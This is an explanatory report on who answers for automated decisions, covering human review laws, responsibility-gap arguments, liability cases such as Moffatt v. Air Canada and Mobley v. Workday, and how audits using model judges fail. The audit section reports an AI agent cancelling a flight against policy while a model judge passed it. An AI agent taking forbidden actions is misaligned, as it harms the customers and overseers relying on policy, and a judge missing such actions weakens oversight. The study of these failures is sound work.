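California's SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline a worker, and it requires a reviewer to look for evidence outside the system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026). CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) gives 1 July 2027 as the date the law's duties begin.

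According to an analysis written for the California Legislature before the final vote, when an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system, a human reviewer must investigate independently and collect supporting information, such as managers' evaluations, the worker's output or interviews with witnesses. The employer can't use the system's output against the worker if nothing corroborates it or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

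This is stricter than Colorado's definition, under which a reviewer could reread the system's own evidence and agree. It also applies before the worker loses anything. But the duty to investigate applies only when an employer relies "primarily" on the software, so employers have a reason to claim it was one factor among several. In that version of the bill, the supporting information could also include online customer reviews. If software flags a driver for low ratings, the reviews behind those ratings are not independent support, so a careful reviewer would look for other evidence, such as a complaint with details the reviewer can confirm in trip records.

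### The moral crumple zone

A named reviewer can also make it easier for an organisation to avoid blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

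In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

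Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so she was partly to blame. They also found that Uber had supervised its safety drivers poorly and had done too little about the complacency that sets in when a person watches a machine that rarely fails. Vasquez was the only one convicted, although Uber had designed her job.

The marketplace's clerk has even less control. Someone else chose the 20-second limit and decided whether the screen would show the photo, but the clerk's name would be on every wrong charge. The legal scholar Ben Green, who examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argues that such policies are worse than useless because they ask people to do something they mostly can't do and make a flawed system look safe enough to use.

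Still, there is evidence that reviewers can catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where faulty software showed some wrong risk scores. Staff followed the recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They knew the work and had other information about the families. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Humans in the Loop* (2025) argues for human involvement in individual benefits decisions, but acknowledges that there is little research on what good oversight looks like.

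Green's objection is strongest where the reviewer has neither the time nor the evidence to disagree, and the hotline study suggests that those conditions can be changed. An organisation that wants to hold reviewers responsible should first give them what they need to do the job, including the power to halt the system when they see the same error repeatedly. Review also can't make up for a bad system, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises against deploying one that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm. Whether the marketplace or its supplier must compensate the seller is a separate question of liability.

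### Testing a reviewer

Participants in a discussion with the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, said it was hard to demonstrate that human involvement was more than token. An auditor can start by calculating the time available for each review, which doesn't require logs. If two clerks each work 35 hours a week and together review 10,000 claims in that time, they have at most 25 seconds per claim on average. Logs can then show how the time varied between cases and whether the clerk opened the photo. A very short time is good evidence that nobody considered the file, but a long time proves little because the clerk may have been away from the desk.

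Override rates are easy to collect and easy to misread. Suppose the system proposes 1,000 charges to sellers, of which 40 are wrong, and three clerks each review all of them:

| Clerk | Wrong charges stopped | Correct charges stopped | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Reads the files | 30 | 10 | 4% |
| Stops 40 at random | about 2 | about 38 | 4% |

An override rate of zero over 1,000 cases is a warning sign unless the system is nearly perfect. But an auditor can't use the rate alone to distinguish a careful clerk from one who overrides at random. To tell them apart, the auditor can have someone else decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the system's recommendations. The sample should include both recommendations the clerk accepted and ones the clerk overrode.

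The most direct test is to plant wrong recommendations. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compares this to mystery shopping, and the EDPS recommends measuring how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. For the refund system, the auditor could take closed cases with a clear answer and change only the recommendation, for example by proposing a charge for thin padding when the photo shows plenty. These cases go into the clerk's normal queue, and the software blocks any payment that results. The auditor should also include closed cases with correct recommendations, to catch a clerk who rejects every recommendation.

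Planted errors have to be about as rare and as subtle as real ones. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If one case in 100 contains a planted error and a clerk reviews 300 cases a day, it takes about 17 working days for the clerk to review 50 planted errors. A clerk who catches 35 of those 50 has a measured detection rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%, a range too wide for ranking individual clerks.

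Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can also make reviewers more cautious about disagreeing, so it is better to use the results first to examine their working conditions. If most clerks approve the charge despite the thick padding in the photo, the marketplace should check whether their screen shows the photo at a readable size and whether they have time to open it. It should also recheck the real charges they approved under the same conditions.

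## Which organisation must answer for the decision

Better working conditions for the clerks may prevent future wrong charges, but the lamp's seller still needs someone to claim the $60 from. Several companies might be responsible. Suppose the software firm built the refund system on another company's model, which runs on a cloud company's servers. The marketplace can blame the software firm, the software firm can blame the model's provider, and the provider can cite terms of use that make customers responsible for whatever they build. A well-known argument in philosophy implies that all of them could be right.

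### The responsibility-gap argument

Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). In outline:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee how it will behave.
2. Nobody has that much control or foresight over a machine that learns.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for what such a machine does.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting so long that it costs the company money. With an older elevator, the manufacturer would be responsible for getting the rules wrong, or the operator for ignoring the manual. But nobody wrote the rules the adaptive elevator was following. Matthias thought society wouldn't give up such machines and would have to face this gap in responsibility.

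The argument was mainly about machines that keep learning in use. A language model that decides refunds usually doesn't, but nobody wrote the rules by which it judges a photo, and its developer can't predict its answer for a particular lamp. So the argument, if it is sound, covers refund systems too.

Answerability means having to explain a decision and put it right, and it doesn't require the control and foresight that seem necessary for moral blame. An employer normally has to pay for an injury that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer chose and trained that employee well. A marketplace could likewise promise to repay every unsupported charge, whether or not anyone was at fault. Matthias considered it unjust to hold people liable for what they can't control. His view is surely right for criminal punishment, but much less convincing for the $60, because the marketplace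 would only be bearing the cost of its own refund policy.

John Danaher argued in 2016 that compensation can leave another gap, because people who suffer serious harm often want to see someone punished who deserves it, and a company that pays without being at fault doesn't satisfy that wish. Few people selling a lamp would want this, but victims of a scheme like Robodebt might. In Robodebt's case there were people to blame, since the scheme used simple arithmetic and government lawyers had warned about it in advance.

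The premise about foresight is also only partly true. A marketplace whose system gets 1% of decisions wrong can't foresee the error over the lamp, but it can expect about 100 errors in every 10,000 decisions. The marketplace also chooses whether to use the system, which decisions to give it, how much money it may move and what happens when evidence is missing. If a default setting charged the seller, the failure came from ordinary code that someone wrote, not from anything the system learned.

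Matthias's premise fits best where reasonable testing would not have revealed the fault. Suppose the model reads 100,000 test photos correctly but wrongly classifies the padding as thin whenever a parcel lies on a striped tablecloth. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the first charge this causes. The marketplace can still return the money, and it is to blame if it lets the error continue after hearing about it. The remaining gap is in blame for errors that nobody could reasonably have expected. The law determines whether the injured person can recover anything.

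### Many hands

Even when everyone involved understands the system, so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He preferred to assign responsibility by asking what each official had contributed and whether they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top because that ignores what that person could actually have known or done, and he rejected blaming the whole organisation because that lets each member off.

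Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Faulty software, missing hardware safeguards, poor testing and a slow response to complaints all contributed. Nissenbaum described three further barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. Her remedies included clear standards of care for programmers and strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm from a defect even if nobody proves carelessness.

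Several people could easily have contributed to the charge for the lamp. An engineer at the software firm added the default because the payment step required a payer. A manager at the marketplace accepted the standard settings. A lawyer approved R3 without asking who pays when the cause is unknown, and a clerk closed the seller's complaint. Each was slightly careless, but none of them decided to take $60 from someone without evidence. If the marketplace has to repay the whole sum, the seller doesn't have to work out how much each person was to blame, and the marketplace has a reason to find out what each of them did.

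### Cascades along the supply chain

Separate companies often handle different parts of a system built on a language model. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a customer-service chatbot whose model comes from one organisation and runs on another's servers. A client's developer adds safety filters and company documents, and users add their own preferences. Each party can usually see and control only the part it manages. The paper uses "cascade" to describe how the effects of these parts build up.

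In one of its examples, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. Another model writes a response to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on someone who may have had a bad afternoon. The classification was probably the worst step, but the service might have decided differently without the added messages.

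Something similar could happen in the lamp case. Suppose the cloud company compresses the model to make it cheaper to run, which makes it slightly worse at reading fine detail. The software firm shrinks photos before sending them, which caused no problems before the model was compressed. The marketplace tells the system to resolve cases without asking for more evidence. Each company tests its own change and finds nothing wrong, but with all three changes in place, the system misses white padding against a white box and decides the case anyway.

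Neumann and Singh conclude that audits should trace data and changes across company boundaries as well as test the model and the finished application. They give examples of the problem but don't measure how often it occurs. Their examples also don't fully support their claim that unintended failures become inevitable when no single party can see all the interactions. Still, an injured person is worse off when responsibility is spread across a chain of companies than when it is spread across many people in one organisation, because no manager can order all the companies to open their files. A court may be able to, but only if the person can afford to go to court.

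### An airline and its chatbot

The simplest legal position is that a company answers for the software it puts in front of customers. The leading example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused the application.

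Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

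Air Canada lost much of the case because it did not supply evidence. It relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so that defence failed. It also produced nothing to show what the reduced fare would have been. The tribunal therefore drew an adverse inference, meaning it assumed the missing evidence would not have helped Air Canada, and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 per flight before taxes and charges.

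The airline's refusal followed its written policy, so an audit that checked only for consistency with the policy would have passed it. The airline still had to pay because its own software had misdescribed the policy. An auditor should therefore check both the company's decisions and the information its system gives customers against the policy.

Small-claims decisions like Moffatt v. Air Canada don't bind other courts. The tribunal also learned nothing about how the chatbot worked or who had supplied it, and inferred carelessness mainly from the wrong answer. That helped Moffatt, since a customer who had to explain a language model's error to get C$650 would probably have given up.

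### A vendor as the employer's agent

Moffatt dealt directly with the company that used the software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at many companies that screened applicants through Workday's platform, and they rejected him every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

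American employment discrimination laws apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. The plaintiff had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the traditional hiring task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward to Workday's software. Judge Rita Lin saw no basis in the laws for treating delegation to software differently from delegation to a person.

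The judge also explained that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove every applicant over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't liable as an agent, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. But according to the complaint, Workday's software did more than mechanically apply the employers' criteria.

At the hearing, Judge Lin had asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges and does not tell the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without liability for agents, it appeared that nobody would be liable. This gap would exist only because the law did not cover the vendor, and not because the tool was a learning machine, since the vendor in this example fully controls and foresees what the tool does.

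The 2024 ruling dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't the same as intending them. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever its purpose. The allegations had not yet been tested.

Later rulings have mostly kept the case alive:

- In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed a nationwide group action on age discrimination, which applicants aged 40 or over could choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar for this step is low.
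- In 2026 the judge rejected Workday's argument that a Supreme Court decision had removed the basis for job applicants' age claims, according to HR Dive. The Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to government agencies' readings of unclear statutes.
- On 22 June 2026 claims under California's own discrimination law survived. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday's liability under that law is direct, so it doesn't depend on first proving that an employer is liable.

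No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up that group and refuse wider class actions, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

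Workday's defence rests partly on who configures the software. TechTarget's *Workday's AI lawsuit defense puts responsibility on users* quotes an earlier motion in which the company said it could not force a customer to make any hiring decision. In the November filings, Workday adds that each employer switches on the disputed features and sets them up itself. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000 applicants, and that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

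If those numbers are right, a rejection by a Workday customer is poor evidence that Workday's AI caused it. But statements from disappointed applicants can't show that the features made no difference either, because they would mostly describe rejection or silence whether or not the employer used the features. A better test would compare how often applicants of different ages advanced with the features on and off. That would require records of each applicant's age, score and outcome, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages.

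The agency theory is also difficult to apply because, in common law, an agent acts under the control of a principal, here the employer, but employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules. In its 2024 ruling, the court even relied on this lack of tight control to explain why suing the vendor would achieve something that suing only its customers would not. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can turn features off, change their settings, audit the results, override individual recommendations or end the contract.

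Most of this list is persuasive, but the power to end the contract shouldn't count for much, because nearly every customer has that power over its suppliers. The power to override decisions matters more, but only to the extent that the employer uses it. A recruiter who never sees the rejected applications can't override those rejections.

### When the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar division of roles in *SCHUFA*, the case on when a credit score is itself an automated decision. A German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

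The German court that referred the case said that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. If the Court had not treated such a score as a decision, the duty to explain it would have fallen on the lender alone, even though only the agency could give the explanation.

*SCHUFA* puts the duty on the credit agency, which holds the evidence but can't fully control whether the duty arises. The agency's score counts as a decision if a bank follows it almost automatically, rather than treating it as information to weigh against other facts. The agency therefore has to know how its customers use its scores, and an auditor can help by measuring how often decisions depart from them. The lender still has its own duties.

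### No defence of autonomy in California

California has addressed the responsibility-gap argument in law. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system it developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law creates no new claim and leaves other defences in place. A defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company can't rely on Matthias's conclusion, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the error, when the claim requires foreseeability. A marketplace could still argue that its supplier was to blame. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot failed without such a law and would probably fail under this one too.

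### Defective software in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise from updates under its control.

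The directive makes these things easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These presumptions go further than the adverse inference in Moffatt's case, which the tribunal did not have to draw.

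However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. A patient injured because hospital software wrongly ranked the case as non-urgent may have a claim, but losing a job, a loan or $60 isn't enough on its own. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in other claims for damages, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

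### Colorado's division of fault

The Colorado General Assembly's act divides responsibility between developer and deployer in the most detail. If someone proves unlawful discrimination under state law in a decision that a system materially influenced, the court divides fault between them according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to. An employer that turns a scheduling tool into a test of applicants' reliability will probably be solely liable for the result.

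The developer also has to tell deployers the system's purpose, its known limits, and how to monitor it and review its output. The court can then compare the deployer's conduct with this guidance. A developer that left a known weakness out of its documentation will find it harder to blame a deployer who relied on the system.

The division works less well further up the supply chain. A component's maker doesn't count as a developer if it has no actual knowledge that someone else has built the component into a decision system. This seems fair to the provider of a general-purpose model, which can't investigate every customer, but it also gives the provider a reason not to ask what customers are building.

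Dividing fault can also leave the injured person with less than the full award. Suppose an applicant wins $100,000, the court finds the employer 70% at fault and the developer 30%, and the developer is bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, the applicant gets $70,000. Under joint and several liability, the applicant could collect the full sum from the employer, which would then have to try to recover $30,000 from the developer. The act doesn't create joint and several liability, and leaves existing law to determine whether it applies.

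These rules apply only to discrimination claims that people can already bring. The act creates no new right to sue, but it provides that using an automated system in a covered decision is no excuse under any state or federal law.

### Who can prevent the error, prove it and pay for it

A liability rule works well if it falls on someone who could have prevented the error, who holds the evidence and whom the injured person can reach. The rules above meet these conditions unevenly:

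| Rule | Who answers | Could prevent the error? | Holds the evidence? | Within the person's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Deployer | Yes, by testing or restricting the chatbot | Most of it, though perhaps not the supplier's logs | Yes, as its customer |
| *Mobley* | Developer, as the employer's agent | Flaws in the software, but not every customer's settings | Scores, but not always the employers' reasons | Only through a long federal case |
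| *SCHUFA* | Producer of the score | Errors in the score | Yes | Yes, by a request or complaint |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | Defects at release and in later updates | Yes, and a court can order disclosure | Yes, but not for purely financial loss |
| Colorado's act | Both, by relative fault | Each for its own part | Split between them | Yes, but only for discrimination |

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Suppose 100 marketplaces use the refund system. The software firm could remove the default once for $20,000, or each marketplace could work around it for $5,000, a total of $500,000. On this view, the firm should bear the loss. If the marketplace's own staff had switched the setting on, the marketplace should bear it instead.

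A seller can't be expected to know which of these happened, so it makes sense to let the injured person claim the full loss from the organisation they dealt with, and to let that organisation recover from its suppliers. The organisation chose those suppliers and can demand logs and warranties before signing. This arrangement fails if the deployer is insolvent, or if the fault shows up only across many deployers. An employer that rejected Mobley once would have seen nothing unusual, and only the vendor could have compared results across all its customers. Direct claims against vendors are most useful in these cases.

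### The lamp seller's claim

None of the newer rules helps the lamp's seller much. The charge doesn't involve discrimination, Colorado's act doesn't cover ordinary refunds, and the $60 is a purely financial loss. *SCHUFA* would matter more if a supplier sold risk scores for sellers and marketplaces suspended people based on them. The reasoning in *Mobley* wouldn't easily apply either, because it depends on discrimination laws that define an employer to include its agents. Under ordinary contract law, an agent for a known principal usually isn't liable on the principal's contract.

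Ordinary contract law is more useful. If the five rules are part of the marketplace's agreement with its sellers, R3 allows the charge only for bad packing. The marketplace took the money, so it should have to justify taking it, and its file doesn't establish how the lamp was packed. The seller doesn't need to show which component failed. If the marketplace withheld the packing photo or the settings history without a good reason, a tribunal could draw the same kind of inference as in Moffatt's case.

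Who should bear the loss in the end depends on the cause:

| Cause of the charge | Who repays the seller | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm shipped the default without disclosing it | Marketplace | Software firm |
| Marketplace's staff switched the default on | Marketplace | Marketplace |
| Model misread the photo, a weakness the firm had disclosed | Marketplace | Mostly the marketplace, if it ignored the warning |
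| Model misread the photo after the provider changed it without notice | Marketplace | Software firm or model provider, depending on their contract |
| Records don't show the cause | Marketplace | Marketplace, unless its contract provides otherwise |

The bottom row describes the actual file, so the marketplace's poor records also cost it any claim against its supplier.

The seller may still decide that suing isn't worthwhile. Moffatt's tribunal fees were C$125, more than the price of the lamp, although the airline had to repay them. When a loss is small, a clear legal right may make no difference unless there is a free complaints process, a regulator or a group claim.

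### Contract terms that move the loss

Companies can shift much of this liability by contract. An indemnity commits one party to cover the other's losses. A liability cap limits what a party can owe, often to the fees paid over a year. Such terms are reasonable when they put a risk on whoever can manage or insure it, but they can also remove a party's reason to prevent errors.

Suppose the default causes 2,000 unsupported charges of $60 at one marketplace, or $120,000 in all. Removing it would cost the software firm $50,000, and the contract caps the firm's liability at $40,000. The repair would save more than twice its cost, but the firm is $10,000 better off leaving the default in place and paying the capped amount. The firm may still remove it to avoid losing the customer. A marketplace could instead negotiate a higher cap for faults in the payment settings, which the firm controls and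 can easily test.

Under Colorado's act, a contract between a developer and a deployer can't make one party cover liability for the other's part in a discriminatory decision. The act makes an exception for a developer that met its documentation duties and whose customer used the system in an unintended way. It also allows insurance and leaves other commercial terms alone. The act voids any clause that has the effect of holding a party harmless but doesn't mention liability caps, so lawyers will probably argue over whether a very low cap has that effect. The EU's product directive is stricter towards manufacturers, which can't exclude or limit their liability to an injured person by contract.

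The seller's agreement with the marketplace may be the biggest obstacle. Many platforms reserve the right to settle disputes at their "sole discretion", require arbitration or rule out group claims. Some courts require a company to use such discretion honestly and for its proper purpose, and consumer law may restrict the clause, but a business seller often gets less protection than a shopper. An auditor should report separately that the file doesn't support the charge under R3 and that the agreement may still let the marketplace keep the money. A marketplace that publishes R3 while relying on the discretion clause also exposes itself to the complaint that its published policy is deceptive.

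Clauses about records matter at least as much for later audits as clauses about money. The marketplace should require the software firm to keep the records an audit needs, and to give notice before it changes a default or replaces the model. It should also require the firm to get the same promises from its own suppliers, because the marketplace has no contract with the model's provider and so can't demand that company's records itself.

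## How an audit itself can go wrong

An audit can be wrong even if the marketplace gets every record it asked its suppliers for. The auditor may check too few decisions, rely on a checker that makes mistakes, or compare the decisions with an answer key that contains errors. The marketplace may also choose which files the auditor sees, or the auditor may soften the findings to keep a client.

### What a clean sample rules out

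Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds that all of them complied with the policy. The system may still break the policy sometimes. If it did so in 1% of decisions, the chance of drawing 300 compliant ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean sample less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. For a marketplace that makes 10,000 decisions a week, that bound allows about 100 violations a week.

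If an audit finds no violations in a sample of n decisions, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is roughly 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 decisions with no violations, and ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes about 30,000. In a sample of 300, a single violation raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

This arithmetic holds only if the auditor drew from a complete list and reached a verdict on every case. If missing records make 15 of the 300 cases undecidable, the share of violations in the sample could be anywhere from zero to 5%. The auditor should report that range rather than quietly drop the 15 cases.

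Random samples work badly for harms that affect few decisions. Suppose 50 of 10,000 weekly decisions charge a seller for bad packing. A random sample of 300 decisions would contain one or two of these charges on average, and none 22% of the time. Checking all 50 charges and a random 250 of the other 9,950 decisions would be better. If ten charges lack evidence and the 250 other decisions are sound, the estimated error rate for all decisions is 10 in 10,000, not 10 in 300, but the rate that matters to sellers is 10 in 50 charges.

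Sometimes no field in the record identifies the dangerous cases, for example when a model misreads messages in a language it handles poorly. The auditor can then use a judge model to sort the decisions into suspicious and unsuspicious ones, and sample from both groups. A sample of only the suspicious ones would leave out every error that the judge failed to flag.

Complaints are an unreliable measure of how common errors are. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are wrongly refused, and 30% of those buyers complain, as do 1% of the other buyers. The complaints file then contains 60 wrong refusals and 98 sound decisions, an error rate of 38% when the true rate is 2%. The 90% error rate alleged against UnitedHealth has the same weakness. Complaints also miss errors that nobody minds or notices. A buyer who gets a refund at hour 60 is unlikely to complain about R1. Complaints can reveal that a fault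 exists, but measuring how often it occurs requires a random sample.

### Correcting for a checker's mistakes

Suppose a model judge reads all the decisions and reports that 8% violate the policy. Earlier tests showed that it catches 80% of real violations and clears 95% of compliant cases. If r is the true violation rate, the judge flags 80% of the violations and 5% of everything else:

0.08 = 0.80r + 0.05(1 − r)

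Solving for r gives

r = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.75 = 4%.

So the true rate is half the reported rate. As with the detector for fabricated photos, most of the flags (here 60%) are false alarms, and the correction can't show which ones.

When violations are rare, the result depends heavily on how often the judge clears compliant cases. Suppose the 95% came from a test in which the judge cleared 190 of 200 compliant cases. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%. At 97%, the corrected violation rate would be about 6.5%, and at 92% or below, every flag could be a false alarm. An auditor using this correction therefore needs a large set of human-checked compliant cases from the same kind of decisions.

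### When checkers disagree

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, scored the same 2,160 customer-service conversations from the airline and retail tests of τ²-bench in several ways, and recorded every change the agent made to the database. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the required actions with an answer key. A model judge reads the conversation and the tool calls, with or without the policy. A simple program at the point of action checks only whether the agent changed a record in tasks that called for a change, and changed none in tasks that didn't.

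A judge's consistency does not show that its verdicts are right. When the judge scored the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed. In one of them, the agent cancelled a flight at the customer's request, although the policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it.

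Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations. They confirmed 11 forbidden changes and found 55 conversations entirely correct. The table shows how the checkers did on these when the judges could read the full conversation.

| Checker | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, without the policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with the policy | 11 | 0 |
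| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Check at the point of action | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 9 |

The stronger model was a better judge without the policy. When given the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also marked most of the correct conversations as failures.

The simple check's score on forbidden changes is less impressive than it looks, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the answer key contained no change, which is what the check tests for. The check caught 24 of the 53 conversations in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about a change. Most of those it missed involved changes that were due but had the wrong content or timing. The check also requires someone to specify in advance whether a change should happen. Im suggests doing this for each type of request, but an airline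 policy allows some cancellations and forbids others, so the type of request often isn't enough to decide.

These results also show that the correction formula stops being useful when a judge flags failures only slightly more often than it flags correctly handled requests. Agents mishandled about 43% of the requests, according to the human labels. Im's figures imply that the GPT-4.1-mini judge used in the main experiment caught only about 8% of those failures and cleared about 97% of the correctly handled requests. The formula's denominator is then about 0.045, so a one-percentage-point change in the reported rate would move the corrected rate by about 22 points.

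The human labels are uncertain too. The two people at first agreed in 65% of cases about whether the agent had followed the policy, and in 74% after they settled on a narrower criterion. None of the four checkers in the main experiment did better on this question than always answering "compliant" would have. Before correcting a judge's error rate, an auditor should find out how often two people agree about the same cases.

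A verifier can also fail because the software around it doesn't give it the information it needs. Im tested a verifier that had to approve each change before the agent could make it, but the software showed it only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail case, the order's status appeared at character 950. The verifier rejected a legitimate change five times because it couldn't see that status, and the system ended the conversation. The model judge then marked the result as a pass. Across the study, such verifiers did not significantly reduce forbidden changes.

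### Judging from a screenshot

Vision-language models have similar problems when they audit agents that work through a computer's screen. In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) gave five models a task description and a final screenshot, and asked whether an agent had completed the task. The models were 82–91% accurate on Mac tasks but only 66–75% on Windows tasks and 68–79% on OSWorld, a third set of tasks. A marketplace should therefore test such an auditor on its own screens rather than rely on a published average.

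Sumyk and Kosovan measured agreement between the models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 across pairs of models and collections. The two strongest models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.76 on the Mac tasks and 0.66 on the Windows tasks. Disagreement is a sensible reason to send a case to a person, but agreement between similar models is weak evidence that they are right.

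Newer models would probably score higher, but some of the difficulty lies in the evidence, because the final screen may not show what happened in the background. A screen that reads "refund issued" looks the same whether or not a person reviewed the buyer's third claim as R4 requires. The study also tested only whether agents had completed their tasks, not whether they had followed a policy.

### Wrong answer keys

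An auditor who tests a system or a judge on cases with known answers relies on those answers being right. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) checked nine public benchmarks in which a model applies written rules to a case, and found errors in the answers, the scoring programs and the cases.

An audit can misjudge a system if its answer key is wrong. One benchmark asks how much tax someone owes. The form has the taxpayer subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative. In one case the subtraction gives −$1,090, and the program that produced the answer key used that figure instead of zero. The key therefore listed a refund of $387, when the taxpayer owed $703. Correcting the error changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key. GPT-6 Luna's score rose from 241 to 261 without any change in its responses, and Haiku 5.5's lead over Gemma 4 shrank from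 14 cases to 4.

In another tax benchmark the answers were right, but the scoring program deleted decimal points. It read a response of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million and rejected it, although the key gave $259,487 and allowed an error of about 10%. The program also rejected every whole number when the right answer was zero. With these faults, it accepted 8 or 9 of each model's 96 answers. After Xiao and Cai fixed both faults, it accepted 87 to 91 of each model's answers, and the ranking of the three models changed.

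Scoring errors can also favour the system under test:

- An agent had to tell managers whether their equipment budgets were sufficient. The scoring program gave full marks to replies with the opposite conclusion, as long as the totals were right.
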